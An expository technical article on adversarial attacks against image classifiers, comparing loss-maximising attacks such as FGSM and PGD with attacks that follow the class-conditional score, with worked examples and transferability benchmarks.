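# Adversarial attacks that move an image toward the data distribution of a target class

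## How attacks on image classifiers use the classification loss

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a neural network labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. Most methods for making such images use the classification loss, the number that training reduces. In these loss-maximising attacks, the attacker changes the pixels to raise one model's loss for the true label or lower its loss for a chosen wrong label. A smaller family, distribution-matching attacks, are designed to move the image toward the region where real images of another class lie, or out of the region of its own class. They use most of the same techniques as loss-maximising attacks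 and differ mainly in the gradient they follow.

### From pixels to a loss

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Call the list x and scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ On ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of the experiments in this field, there are 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

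$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}$$

The classifier's label for the image is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of how wrong that output is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image with label y comes down to

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y|x).$$

The loss is about 0.01 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

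Training adjusts the weights of the network so that this loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss depends on each weight, can just as well compute how it depends on each pixel value, and the resulting list of 150,528 derivatives is the gradient $\nabla_x L$. Since the loss is minus the log probability,

$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = -\nabla_x \log p(y|x),$$

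and a step that raises the loss for label y is the very same step as one that descends log p(y|x). Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, write both kinds of loss-maximising attack in this form. Differentiating the softmax shows what the gradient contains:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y|x) = \nabla_x f_y(x) - \sum_k p(k|x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x)$$

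The classifier gradient is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the image x. It equals the gradient of the logit for y minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits, so a change to the image that raises every logit equally has no effect on log p(y|x). The gradient depends only on what distinguishes the classes from one another, and not on whether the altered image resembles a real photograph of anything. This is its main difference from the class-conditional score, the gradient of log p(x|y).

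### Budget, goal and access

Without a limit on the change, an attack would be trivial because the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else. Attackers therefore work within a perturbation budget, ε, which usually caps how much each colour value can change. The images within this cap form an ℓ∞ ball around the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use this cap as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but acknowledge that fuller notions of perceptual similarity are needed.

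A common setting is ε = 16/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 16 levels, or about 6% of the full range. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A red value of 250 can go down to 234 but only up to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. The panda example used a much smaller ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

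An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. With 1,000 classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Attackers often lack this access to the victim model, but they can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and try it on the victim. If it works there too, the example transfers. The untargeted success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim mislabels, and the targeted success rate is the share that it labels as the target class t. Some researchers count only examples that already fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability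 of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this version the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular measure. For a strong attack, the two ways of counting give nearly the same rate, because nearly every example fools the surrogate.

### One large step, or many small ones

Goodfellow and colleagues' method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels near the original image. Under a per-value cap, the best way to raise a linear function is to move every value by the full ε, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative. That gives the untargeted rule, and the targeted rule follows by descending the loss for t:

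$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)) \qquad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t)) \qquad \text{(targeted)}$$

The size of each derivative drops out. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

A classifier with three grey pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Let its logits be

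$$f_A = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_B = -2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 1.2,$$

and let the image be (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), or 153, 102 and 51 in file levels, with true class A. The logits come to 1.0 and 0.6, so the softmax gives A a probability of 0.599 and the classifier is right. The loss is 0.513. Its gradient is −(1 − 0.599) times the difference between the two weight vectors, which is (4, −3, 2). With ε = 16/255 the attack runs as follows.

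| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 153 | 102 | 51 |
| Derivative of the loss | −1.61 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| FGSM step | −16 | +16 | −16 |
| Value after | 137 | 118 | 35 |

On the new image the logits are 0.749 and 0.914. The probability of A has dropped to 0.459, the loss has risen to 0.779, and the label has flipped to B. (With only two classes, lowering the loss for B produces the identical step. With 1,000 classes the untargeted and targeted steps are generally different.)

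The gap between the logits moved by ε × (4 + 3 + 2), or about 0.565. Every pixel adds to that sum, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though the cap on each pixel stays fixed. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. In an image of 150,528 values, an average weight difference of 0.00006 would be enough for the same shift. For a two-class linear model such as this one, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, though the images are almost entirely black and white.

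For a deep network the linear picture holds only approximately. The gradient changes as the image moves, so a full-sized step can follow a direction that stopped being a good one partway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many small steps of size α instead. It recomputes the gradient each time and then clips the result back into the budget around the original image $x_0$:

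$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x_0-\varepsilon,\;x_0+\varepsilon]}\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n,y))\big) \qquad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x_0-\varepsilon,\;x_0+\varepsilon]}\big(x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n,t))\big) \qquad \text{(targeted)}$$

With a budget of 16/255, if a red value started at 100 and a step raises it to 118, clipping lowers it to 116. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The same procedure is called iterative FGSM when it starts from the unmodified image. Zhu and colleagues use steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which take longer to converge.

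Because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor ones. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks of small images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

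### Success on one model, failure on the next

PGD is very good at raising one model's loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) used untargeted PGD at ε = 16/255 to attack ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The resulting images all fooled ResNet-50. On 17 other models, the fooling rate ranged from 54% to 1%. It was lowest on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and share little of ResNet-50's design.

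Targeted examples transfer to other networks less often than untargeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and picked for each a target label very different in meaning from the true one. They minimised the cross-entropy loss for the target label with Adam, a general-purpose optimiser. This is the same objective as targeted PGD, with a different step rule. The network used to make each image always gave it the target label, but the other four networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. Untargeted examples from the same study fooled other networks 61% to 95% of the time. The average change to the targeted images was about 23 levels per colour value, more than a cap of 16 would permit, and larger changes did not help, so a small budget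 does not explain the low transfer rate.

To see why untargeted attacks transfer between networks more easily than targeted ones, Liu and colleagues mapped the five networks' decision regions, the sets of images that a network gives the same label. They varied one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one network's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the label each network gave at every point on the resulting plane. The region with the correct label was a small patch around the photograph, and its edge was in nearly the same place for all five networks. Farther out, the networks disagreed about the label, even the three ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. An untargeted attack only has to leave the central patch, so a step across one network's edge is likely to cross the others' as well, but a targeted attack has to land in the region of one particular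 label, which is elsewhere in another network.

The first half of this account has independent support. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the decision boundaries of two models are closer to each other than the data points are to either boundary. The second half has weaker support, because it is based on a two-dimensional slice, around a single photograph, of a space with many thousands of dimensions. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels within that slice, so most target labels were missing from it. That helps to explain why one-step targeted attacks mostly failed even on the network they were made on, but it may not apply to PGD, which is not confined to a plane.

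In the same paper, however, Liu and colleagues optimised each image against four networks at once, and the fifth network gave the target label to between 11% and 46% of the images. The networks' regions for a target label must therefore overlap to some extent, but an attack on a single model usually misses the overlap.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and ε = 16/255. Untargeted iterative FGSM fooled ResNet-50, the surrogate network used to compute the attack, in 99.6% of cases, but fooled seven other ordinarily trained networks in only 7.5% to 36.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 in only 49.2% of cases but did better than the iterative version on each of the other seven. Some of that advantage may come from the size of the perturbation, since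 a single step changes every value by the maximum allowed amount. Wang and colleagues attribute the iterative attack's poor transfer to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

The contrast is starker among targeted attacks. One that computes its gradient on the image and random crops of it reached the target label every time on ResNet-50, but only 0.9% to 13.6% of the time on the other seven networks. L2T, the best of the targeted attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient, reached it 41.5% to 93.6% of the time on those seven. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the benchmark's five defended models. L2T searches for a new combination of transformations at every step, but it used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate and had no larger budget than the other attacks. So for many photographs, there is an image within 16 levels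 of the original that most ordinary networks will assign to the target class, but it is difficult to find from one model's gradient.

The loss offers little guidance in that search because it is close to zero everywhere deep inside the surrogate's region for t, including places that no other network would label t. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives the strictest version of the boundary account, in which an example transfers exactly when one of the victim's own boundaries lies between the original and the altered image. This is true almost by definition and does not explain why the boundaries are where they are. Zhu and colleagues make a similar objection to loss-maximising attacks in general: nobody has explained why lowering p(y|x) on one model should mislead another with different weights. They propose looking at the distribution of the training images, which different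 classifiers have in common.

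## The class-conditional score and how it differs from the classifier gradient

The training images of class y that different classifiers have in common are a sample from the class-conditional density p(x|y), which measures how likely the image x is among real images of class y. A classifier instead outputs p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x. These probabilities add up to 1 over the labels for every image, so even random noise gets a label. The density p(x|y) integrates to 1 over images, and for random noise it can be close to zero for every class.

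Nobody can write down p(x|y) for photographs, but an attacker does not need its value. The attacker needs to know which change of pixels would raise it, and that is the class-conditional score:

$$s_y(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x|y)$$

The score contains one number for every pixel value. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, define the score of any density as the gradient of its logarithm and describe it as a vector field that points in the direction where the log density grows fastest. Using the logarithm avoids having to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, which is usually impossible for images. In the log density, this constant is only an added number, so it drops out of the gradient.

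In most of the literature on attacks, "score" means a confidence score, a number that a particular model outputs for each class, such as a probability. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses "score-based" for attacks that rely on these numbers, as opposed to attacks that use the model's gradient or only its final label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still uses the term in that sense. A score-based attacker of this kind sends the victim model slightly altered copies of an image and either estimates a gradient from the changes in its output or tries random changes and keeps those that lower the correct class's score. The class-conditional score is instead a property of the data and can be defined without a model. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) uses "score-based" for a method built on density gradients, so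 the term can refer to either kind of attack.

### What the classifier gradient leaves out

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

$$p(x|y) = \frac{p(y|x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

Here p(x) is the density of the image among all images, whatever their class, and p(y) is the share of images that belong to class y. Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. The share p(y) does not depend on x, so it disappears:

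$$s_y(x) = \nabla_x \log p(y|x) + \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Kollovieh and colleagues use this identity to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise, as do Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. A classifier supplies the first term and the diffusion model supplies the second, and together they produce images of a chosen class. A loss-maximising attack uses only the first term and omits the second, which points toward places where images are common, whatever their class.

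The omitted term is itself made of class scores. The overall density is a mixture of the class densities, $p(x) = \sum_k p(k)\,p(x|k)$, and the gradient of each p(x|k) is p(x|k) times its score. Differentiating the mixture and dividing by p(x) gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_k \frac{p(k)\,p(x|k)}{p(x)}\, s_k(x) = \sum_k p(k|x)\, s_k(x).$$

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) derives this for two classes, and *DELTA* (2025) uses the same weighted average for any number of them. Putting it into the Bayes identity shows what a loss-maximising attack would follow if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right:

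$$\nabla_x \log p(y|x) = s_y(x) - \sum_k p(k|x)\, s_k(x)$$

The true classifier gradient is the score of class y minus the average of all the class scores, weighted by how probable each class is. It points toward y relative to the other classes, and any component that all the class scores share cancels because the weights add up to 1. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs of every class, so if an image loses that regularity, each class score will contain a component that restores it. The subtraction removes this component, and nothing in what is left keeps the image where data are dense.

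With two classes, A and B, the formula shortens to

$$\nabla_x \log p(B|x) = p(A|x)\,\big(s_B(x) - s_A(x)\big).$$

At a peak of A's density, the score of A is zero, so the classifier gradient for B and the score of B point in the same direction. Their directions diverge as the image moves away from the peak. The factor p(A|x) also makes the classifier gradient shrink toward zero once the image is firmly in B's region, whereas the score of B does so only near a peak or another flat spot of B's density.

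*Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Gaussian classes. If every class has variance 1 in every direction, the score of class k is its mean minus the image x. The classifier gradient is the target class's score minus the score of the overall distribution. The x cancels in this subtraction, leaving the target's mean minus a weighted average of all the class means, where only the weights depend on x. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the classifier gradient may lead into a low-density region, while the score leads straight to the target's mean.

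The idea also improved the images from a diffusion model guided by an ordinary ResNet classifier on ImageNet. Halving the factor on the logits in the subtracted part, which halves the average and evens out its weights, lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 6.20 to 5.27. This result fits the analysis but does not test it cleanly, because the classifier supplied logit gradients in place of true class scores and the diffusion model was already keeping the images realistic.

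### Two Gaussian classes

An example with two pixel values shows how far apart the class-conditional score and the classifier gradient can lead. Classes A and B are equally common and Gaussian, with means (−2, −0.1) and (2, 0.1). Both have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The second coordinate can stand for the many directions in pixel space along which real images hardly vary.

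The score of a Gaussian is the mean minus the position, divided by the variance in each coordinate:

$$s_A(x) = \big(-2 - x_1,\; 100(-0.1 - x_2)\big), \qquad s_B(x) = \big(2 - x_1,\; 100(0.1 - x_2)\big)$$

The score of class B minus the score of class A is (4, 20) everywhere. The log-odds, the logarithm of p(B|x)/p(A|x), are therefore $4x_1 + 20x_2$. The best possible classifier labels an image B when this number is positive, and it is right about 98.7% of the time.

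Suppose the attack starts at A's mean, where the log-odds are −10. Both directions initially point along (4, 20). The classifier gradient keeps that direction, so an attack that follows it moves in a straight line and takes the shortest path to the boundary. The path has length $10/\sqrt{4^2+20^2}$, or 0.49, and ends near (−1.90, 0.38). Almost all of the movement is in the second coordinate, where each unit adds five times as much to the log-odds as a unit in the first.

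Followed in very small steps, the score path soon turns, because the score's second component shrinks to zero as $x_2$ approaches 0.1. The path then runs along $x_2 = 0.1$ toward B's mean and crosses the boundary near (−0.5, 0.1), a straight-line distance of 1.51 from the start.

| | Position | Distance from start | Log density under B, relative to its peak | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
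| Start | (−2, −0.1) | 0 | −10.0 | 0.00005 |
| Classifier gradient, at the boundary | (−1.90, 0.38) | 0.49 | −11.6 | 0.5 |
| Score path, same distance | (−1.55, 0.10) | 0.49 | −6.3 | 0.015 |
| Score path, at the boundary | (−0.50, 0.10) | 1.51 | −3.1 | 0.5 |
| Score path, at $x_1 = 0$ | (0, 0.10) | 2.01 | −2.0 | 0.88 |

Following the classifier gradient raised the probability of B from 0.00005 to 0.5 but made the image less typical of B than it was at the start. The probability rose because the log density fell further under A, from its peak to 11.6 below it, than under B. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, a fraction $e^{-c}$ of a class's images have a log density at least $c$ below the peak. About 1 image of B in 100,000 is therefore at least as unusual as the image at the end of the straight line, compared with about 1 in 23 for the point where the score path crosses the decision boundary.

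At (−1.90, 0.38) the score of A is (−0.1, −48.1) and the score of B is (3.9, −28.1). Both have a large negative second component, which points back toward the data. The classifier gradient is half the difference between the score of B and the score of A, (2, 10), and it points further away from the data. Adding the average of the two scores, (1.9, −38.1), to the classifier gradient gives the score of B, as the Bayes identity requires.

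Suppose a second classifier uses only the first coordinate and labels an image B when $x_1$ is above 0. It is right 97.7% of the time, nearly as often as the first. The score path fools it as soon as $x_1$ passes 0, but the point (−1.90, 0.38) does not. Extending the straight line to the score path's length of 2.01 units would still not fool it, because the line would only reach $x_1 = -1.61$. The line reaches $x_1 = 0$ only after 10.2 units, where $x_2$ is 98 standard deviations from B's mean.

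This two-pixel example illustrates the argument for distribution-matching attacks. Two accurate classifiers may weigh the coordinates very differently, but both have to label most images of B correctly, so an image in the midst of B's own images will usually fool both. However, the image has to move farther to get there. At a budget of 0.49 (straight-line distance, not a cap on each value), the classifier gradient brings the image to the first classifier's boundary, while the score path fools neither classifier. Following the score can therefore do worse than following the loss when the budget is too small to reach the target's region. The example cannot show whether 16/255 is too small for photographs.

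### Trained models and estimated scores

The formulas so far describe the true p(y|x), but an attacker differentiates a trained model, whose logit gradients need not equal the class scores. They would be equal if each logit $f_k(x)$ were the logarithm of p(k)p(x|k). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show why cross-entropy training does not ensure this. The softmax ignores a change shared by all the logits, so adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. In the Gaussian example, a network could output the two log densities as its logits, or it could output 0 for A and $4x_1 + 20x_2$ for B. The labels and probabilities would be identical, but the second network's logit gradients would be 0 and (4, 20) everywhere, so they would contain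 no information about where the data lie.

Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless conjecture that ordinary training partly aligns the logits with the real densities by accident. That would explain why logit gradients often show recognisable structure.

The gradient of the loss does not have this ambiguity, but it can be wrong in another way. Sahu and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities can approach the correct ones while its gradients do not. They add a ripple with height 1/n and frequency n to the true probability. As n grows, the ripple's height approaches zero, but its slope, roughly height times frequency, stays near 1. They simulated this with two classes in 50 dimensions. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the divergence between the true and modelled label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a taller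 ripple, of height $1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still fell about tenfold, but the error grew from about 4 to about 300.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the model is as smooth as the true probabilities, a small divergence guarantees a small gradient error, although the bound grows with the number of dimensions. They acknowledge that some of the proof's conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

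A loss-maximising attack therefore departs from the class score for two reasons, the subtracted average and the model's own error. Only the model's error can directly explain why an adversarial example fails to transfer. If two classifiers both computed the true p(y|x), they would have the same decision boundaries, and any image that fooled one would fool the other. The subtracted average affects transfer indirectly, by allowing the attack to move the image into regions with few training images, where two models need not agree.

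The score also has errors, because an attacker has to estimate it from images. Song and Ermon do this with score matching, which trains a network to output the gradient of a log density using only samples. One obstacle they identify is that if real images lie exactly on a thin manifold, the density is zero everywhere else and the score is undefined. When they trained a score network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its loss fluctuated irregularly. The loss settled once they added Gaussian noise to the images with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 colour scale, which people can hardly see.

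The other obstacle is sparse data. Song and Ermon estimated the score of a mixture of two Gaussians centred on (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and the estimates were reliable only close to the two centres. A targeted attack starts from an image of another class, where images of the target class are scarce. In the example with Gaussian classes A and B, a formula gives the exact score of B at A's mean, but only about 1 in 22,000 images of B is that far out, so an estimate from samples would have almost no data there. Song and Ermon add noise of several strengths to the data, which spreads the classes into the gaps between them. Diffusion models use the same idea.

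### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics, which began as a description of how molecules move, turns a score into a way of producing images. Start anywhere and repeat the update

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\, s_y(x_n) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\; z_n,$$

where α is the step size and $z_n$ is a fresh list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The first addition moves the image uphill in log density, and the second shakes it. As the steps become smaller and their number grows without limit, the distribution of $x_n$ approaches p(x|y) under some regularity conditions, and the starting point no longer matters. For steps of finite size the result is slightly off. An accept-or-reject test called Metropolis–Hastings can correct the error, though Song and Ermon note that practitioners often ignore it.

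A one-dimensional Gaussian with variance σ² shows why this works. Each step multiplies the distance from the mean by 1 − α/σ², and the noise then adds a variance of 2α. The spread stops changing when the variance V satisfies

$$V = \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\Big)^2 V + 2\alpha, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \alpha/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

For small α this is approximately σ², the correct value. With α = 0.005 and the variances of the example above, V is 1.0025 in the first coordinate (instead of 1) and 0.0133 in the second (instead of 0.01). If α exceeds 0.02, the second coordinate overshoots by more at every step and the procedure diverges.

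Without the noise, the 2α disappears from the equation and only V = 0 solves it, so every run ends at the mean. *Supervised Score-Based Modeling by Gradient Boosting* (2024) states more generally that the noise is injected to capture the distribution instead of its maximum. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise observe that Langevin sampling without noise recovers the modes (peaks) of the density.

The mode of a distribution has a higher log density than a typical sample, and the gap grows with the number of dimensions. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, samples are on average d/2 below the peak in log density. That gap is 1 in two dimensions and 75,264 in 150,528 dimensions, where a sampler would practically never return anything near the peak. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but the same pattern seems to hold for them. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen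 and Garg searched for images to which diffusion models assign unusually high density. They often found cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no such images.

### From sampling to an attack

Distribution-matching attacks use the Langevin update without its noise. Zhu and colleagues first write the update with noise, then describe their targeted attack as an approximation of the noiseless version. *Probability Distribution-Guided Adversarial Sample Attacks* (2023), which proposes a closely related attack, deliberately removes the noise and calls the result static sampling. It also equates the gradient of the classifier's log p(t|x) with the class-conditional score. For a classifier with correct probabilities, the two are equal only where the gradient of log p(x) is zero.

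An attacker has good reasons to leave out the noise. The result of a converged Langevin run doesn't depend on the starting image, so it would be some image of the target class and not an altered version of the original. The noise would also be too large for the budget, since a Langevin step size of 2/255 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 at each step, or 32 levels per colour value, when the cap is 16. But without the noise, the method is gradient ascent on log p(x|t) toward a nearby peak, and the theorem about exact samples no longer applies.

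The untargeted attack has even less to do with sampling. It moves against the score of the image's own class, toward lower density, so it has no distribution to converge to. It also may not change the label. If an image starts at (−2, −0.11), slightly below A's mean in the second coordinate, descending A's density drives $x_2$ down without limit and makes $4x_1 + 20x_2$ ever more negative. The image leaves A's distribution while the classifier assigns A an ever higher probability. From (−2, −0.09), the same procedure moves the image up and across the boundary. Zhu and colleagues' hypothesis that models can hardly classify such images correctly is therefore an empirical claim about trained networks, not a mathematical guarantee.

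In practice, these attacks also use the signed steps and clipping of PGD. Taking signs turns (4, 20) into (1, 1). A small enough step still raises the density, but the image follows a different path. Adding back the Langevin noise would not make signed steps sample from the right distribution. In one dimension, steps of constant size toward the mean μ, combined with this noise, sample from a density proportional to $e^{-|x-\mu|}$ in the limit of small steps. This density has variance 2 regardless of σ, so both coordinates of the example would have variance 2 instead of 1 and 0.01.

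Clipping then keeps the perturbation within the budget, so at best the attack finds the image with the highest target-class density inside a small box around the original. The image with the highest density overall may be far outside that box.

In the Gaussian example, signs and clipping change the comparison between the two attacks. If the change in each coordinate is capped at ε, with ε between 0.2 and 4, signed steps along the score of B end close to (−2 + ε, 0.1), and signed steps along the classifier gradient end at (−2 + ε, −0.1 + ε). The first coordinate is the same in both, so the classifier that uses only $x_1$ changes its label at the same cap for either attack, just above 2, and the score no longer has an advantage there. On the classifier that uses both coordinates, the classifier gradient needs a cap of only about 0.42, against 1.5 for the score. The resulting images still differ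 in their density under B. At ε = 2, the log density is 2 below its peak for the score path and 164 below for the classifier gradient. That difference affects transfer only if the victim model responds to the second coordinate in a way that the surrogate does not.

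## Training a surrogate so that its gradient follows the score

Song and Ermon estimated the score with a separate network. Three attacks from 2022 and 2023 instead adapt the surrogate classifier so that its gradient comes closer to the score, then run an ordinary gradient attack on the adapted model. Nobody can compute the true score of photographs to compare the gradient with it, so all three attacks use score matching, the technique behind Song and Ermon's network. Aapo Hyvärinen introduced score matching in 2005 for fitting statistical models whose normalising constant is unknown.

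### Comparing a gradient with an unknown score

Suppose that g(x) gives an arrow for every image x, with one component $g_i$ per pixel value. Its agreement with the score of class y is the average dot product of the two over images of that class. The density p(x|y) times the score is just the gradient of the density, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x|y)}[\,g \cdot s_y\,] = \int p(x|y)\; g \cdot s_y \; dx = \int g \cdot \nabla_x p(x|y)\; dx.$$

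Integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to g:

$$\int g \cdot \nabla_x p(x|y)\; dx = -\int p(x|y) \sum_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}\, dx = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x|y)}\Big[\sum_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the score, only the derivatives of g and an average over images of class y, which we can estimate from training images. The sum of derivatives is negative where the surrounding arrows converge. Arrows that match the score point toward real images from their surroundings, so they converge there, and we can measure this convergence without knowing the density.

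We can check the formula on the second coordinate of class B in the Gaussian example, which has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Let g(x) = a(0.1 − x), which points toward the mean with adjustable strength a. Its derivative is −a, so the formula gives an average agreement of a. To calculate the same average directly, we multiply g(x) by the score, 100(0.1 − x), and get 100a(0.1 − x)². The average of this product is 100a × 0.01 = a, which matches the formula.

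### Intrinsic Adversarial Attack

Zhu, Sun and Li proposed the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022). They observed that some images fool several target models with only a little Gaussian noise added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better than others, whichever source model the attacker uses. They hypothesised that such images lie where the true density is low and models are poorly trained. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, also reports that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions.

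The noise observation also has a simpler explanation. If a little random noise changes an image's label, the image was probably close to a decision boundary, so an attack needs only a small change to cross it. Low density and closeness to a boundary may often coincide, but adding noise does not distinguish between them.

The attack aims to lower the density of the data as effectively as possible, so its ideal direction is down the gradient of the joint density p(x, y). Since p(x, y) = p(x|y)p(y) and p(y) does not depend on the image, the gradient of log p(x, y) with respect to the image is the class-conditional score. Zhu, Sun and Li therefore try to increase the alignment between the attack direction and this gradient. A natural measure of alignment is the average dot product between the score and the classifier gradient, with the classifier gradient scaled to length 1 at every image so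 that steeper gradients do not count as better aligned. The integration by parts above turns this average into one that can be computed from training images.

The attack changes two features of an already trained network to improve the alignment, and it leaves the weights as they are. One is the activation function. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The attack replaces it with a smooth version,

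$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

whose slope rises gradually. At β = 10 the slope is 0.27 at z = −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at z = 0.1. A larger β makes the curve more like ReLU.

The other change weakens the later layers. ResNet-50 consists mainly of residual blocks, each of which takes an input z and outputs z + F(z), where F is a short stack of layers. The attack multiplies F(z) by λ. When λ is below 1, a larger share of the signal passes through the block unchanged, and so does a larger share of the gradient during backpropagation.

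Wang and colleagues report using Bayesian optimisation to choose β and λ. The method tries a few pairs of values, fits a statistical model to the alignment each pair achieved, and uses the model to pick the most promising pair to try next. It suits cases like this one, where there are few parameters to tune and each evaluation takes a lot of computation. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the modified network.

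Zhu, Sun and Li report that the method improved transfer in all their comparisons and beat the best earlier attacks. Wang and colleagues' benchmark supports the claim of improved transfer. They ran the attack on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM, a version of iterative FGSM that averages the gradient over steps. The modified network gave higher untargeted success rates than the original on all twelve other models, including the five defended ones. The table covers four of these models and includes two other attacks that change the surrogate's gradient.

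| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, unmodified network | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| Linear backpropagation | 87.7% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 37.2% | 46.6% |
| Intrinsic Adversarial Attack | 81.7% | 55.2% | 19.5% | 40.7% | 48.1% |

The Skip Gradient Method takes more of the gradient from the connections that bypass F, which has much the same effect as a small λ. Linear backpropagation computes the gradient as if the ReLUs were not there, so it also removes their jumps. Neither method uses the data distribution, yet each comes within two percentage points of the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack on average. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the changes to the network, and the alignment measure may mainly help tune them.

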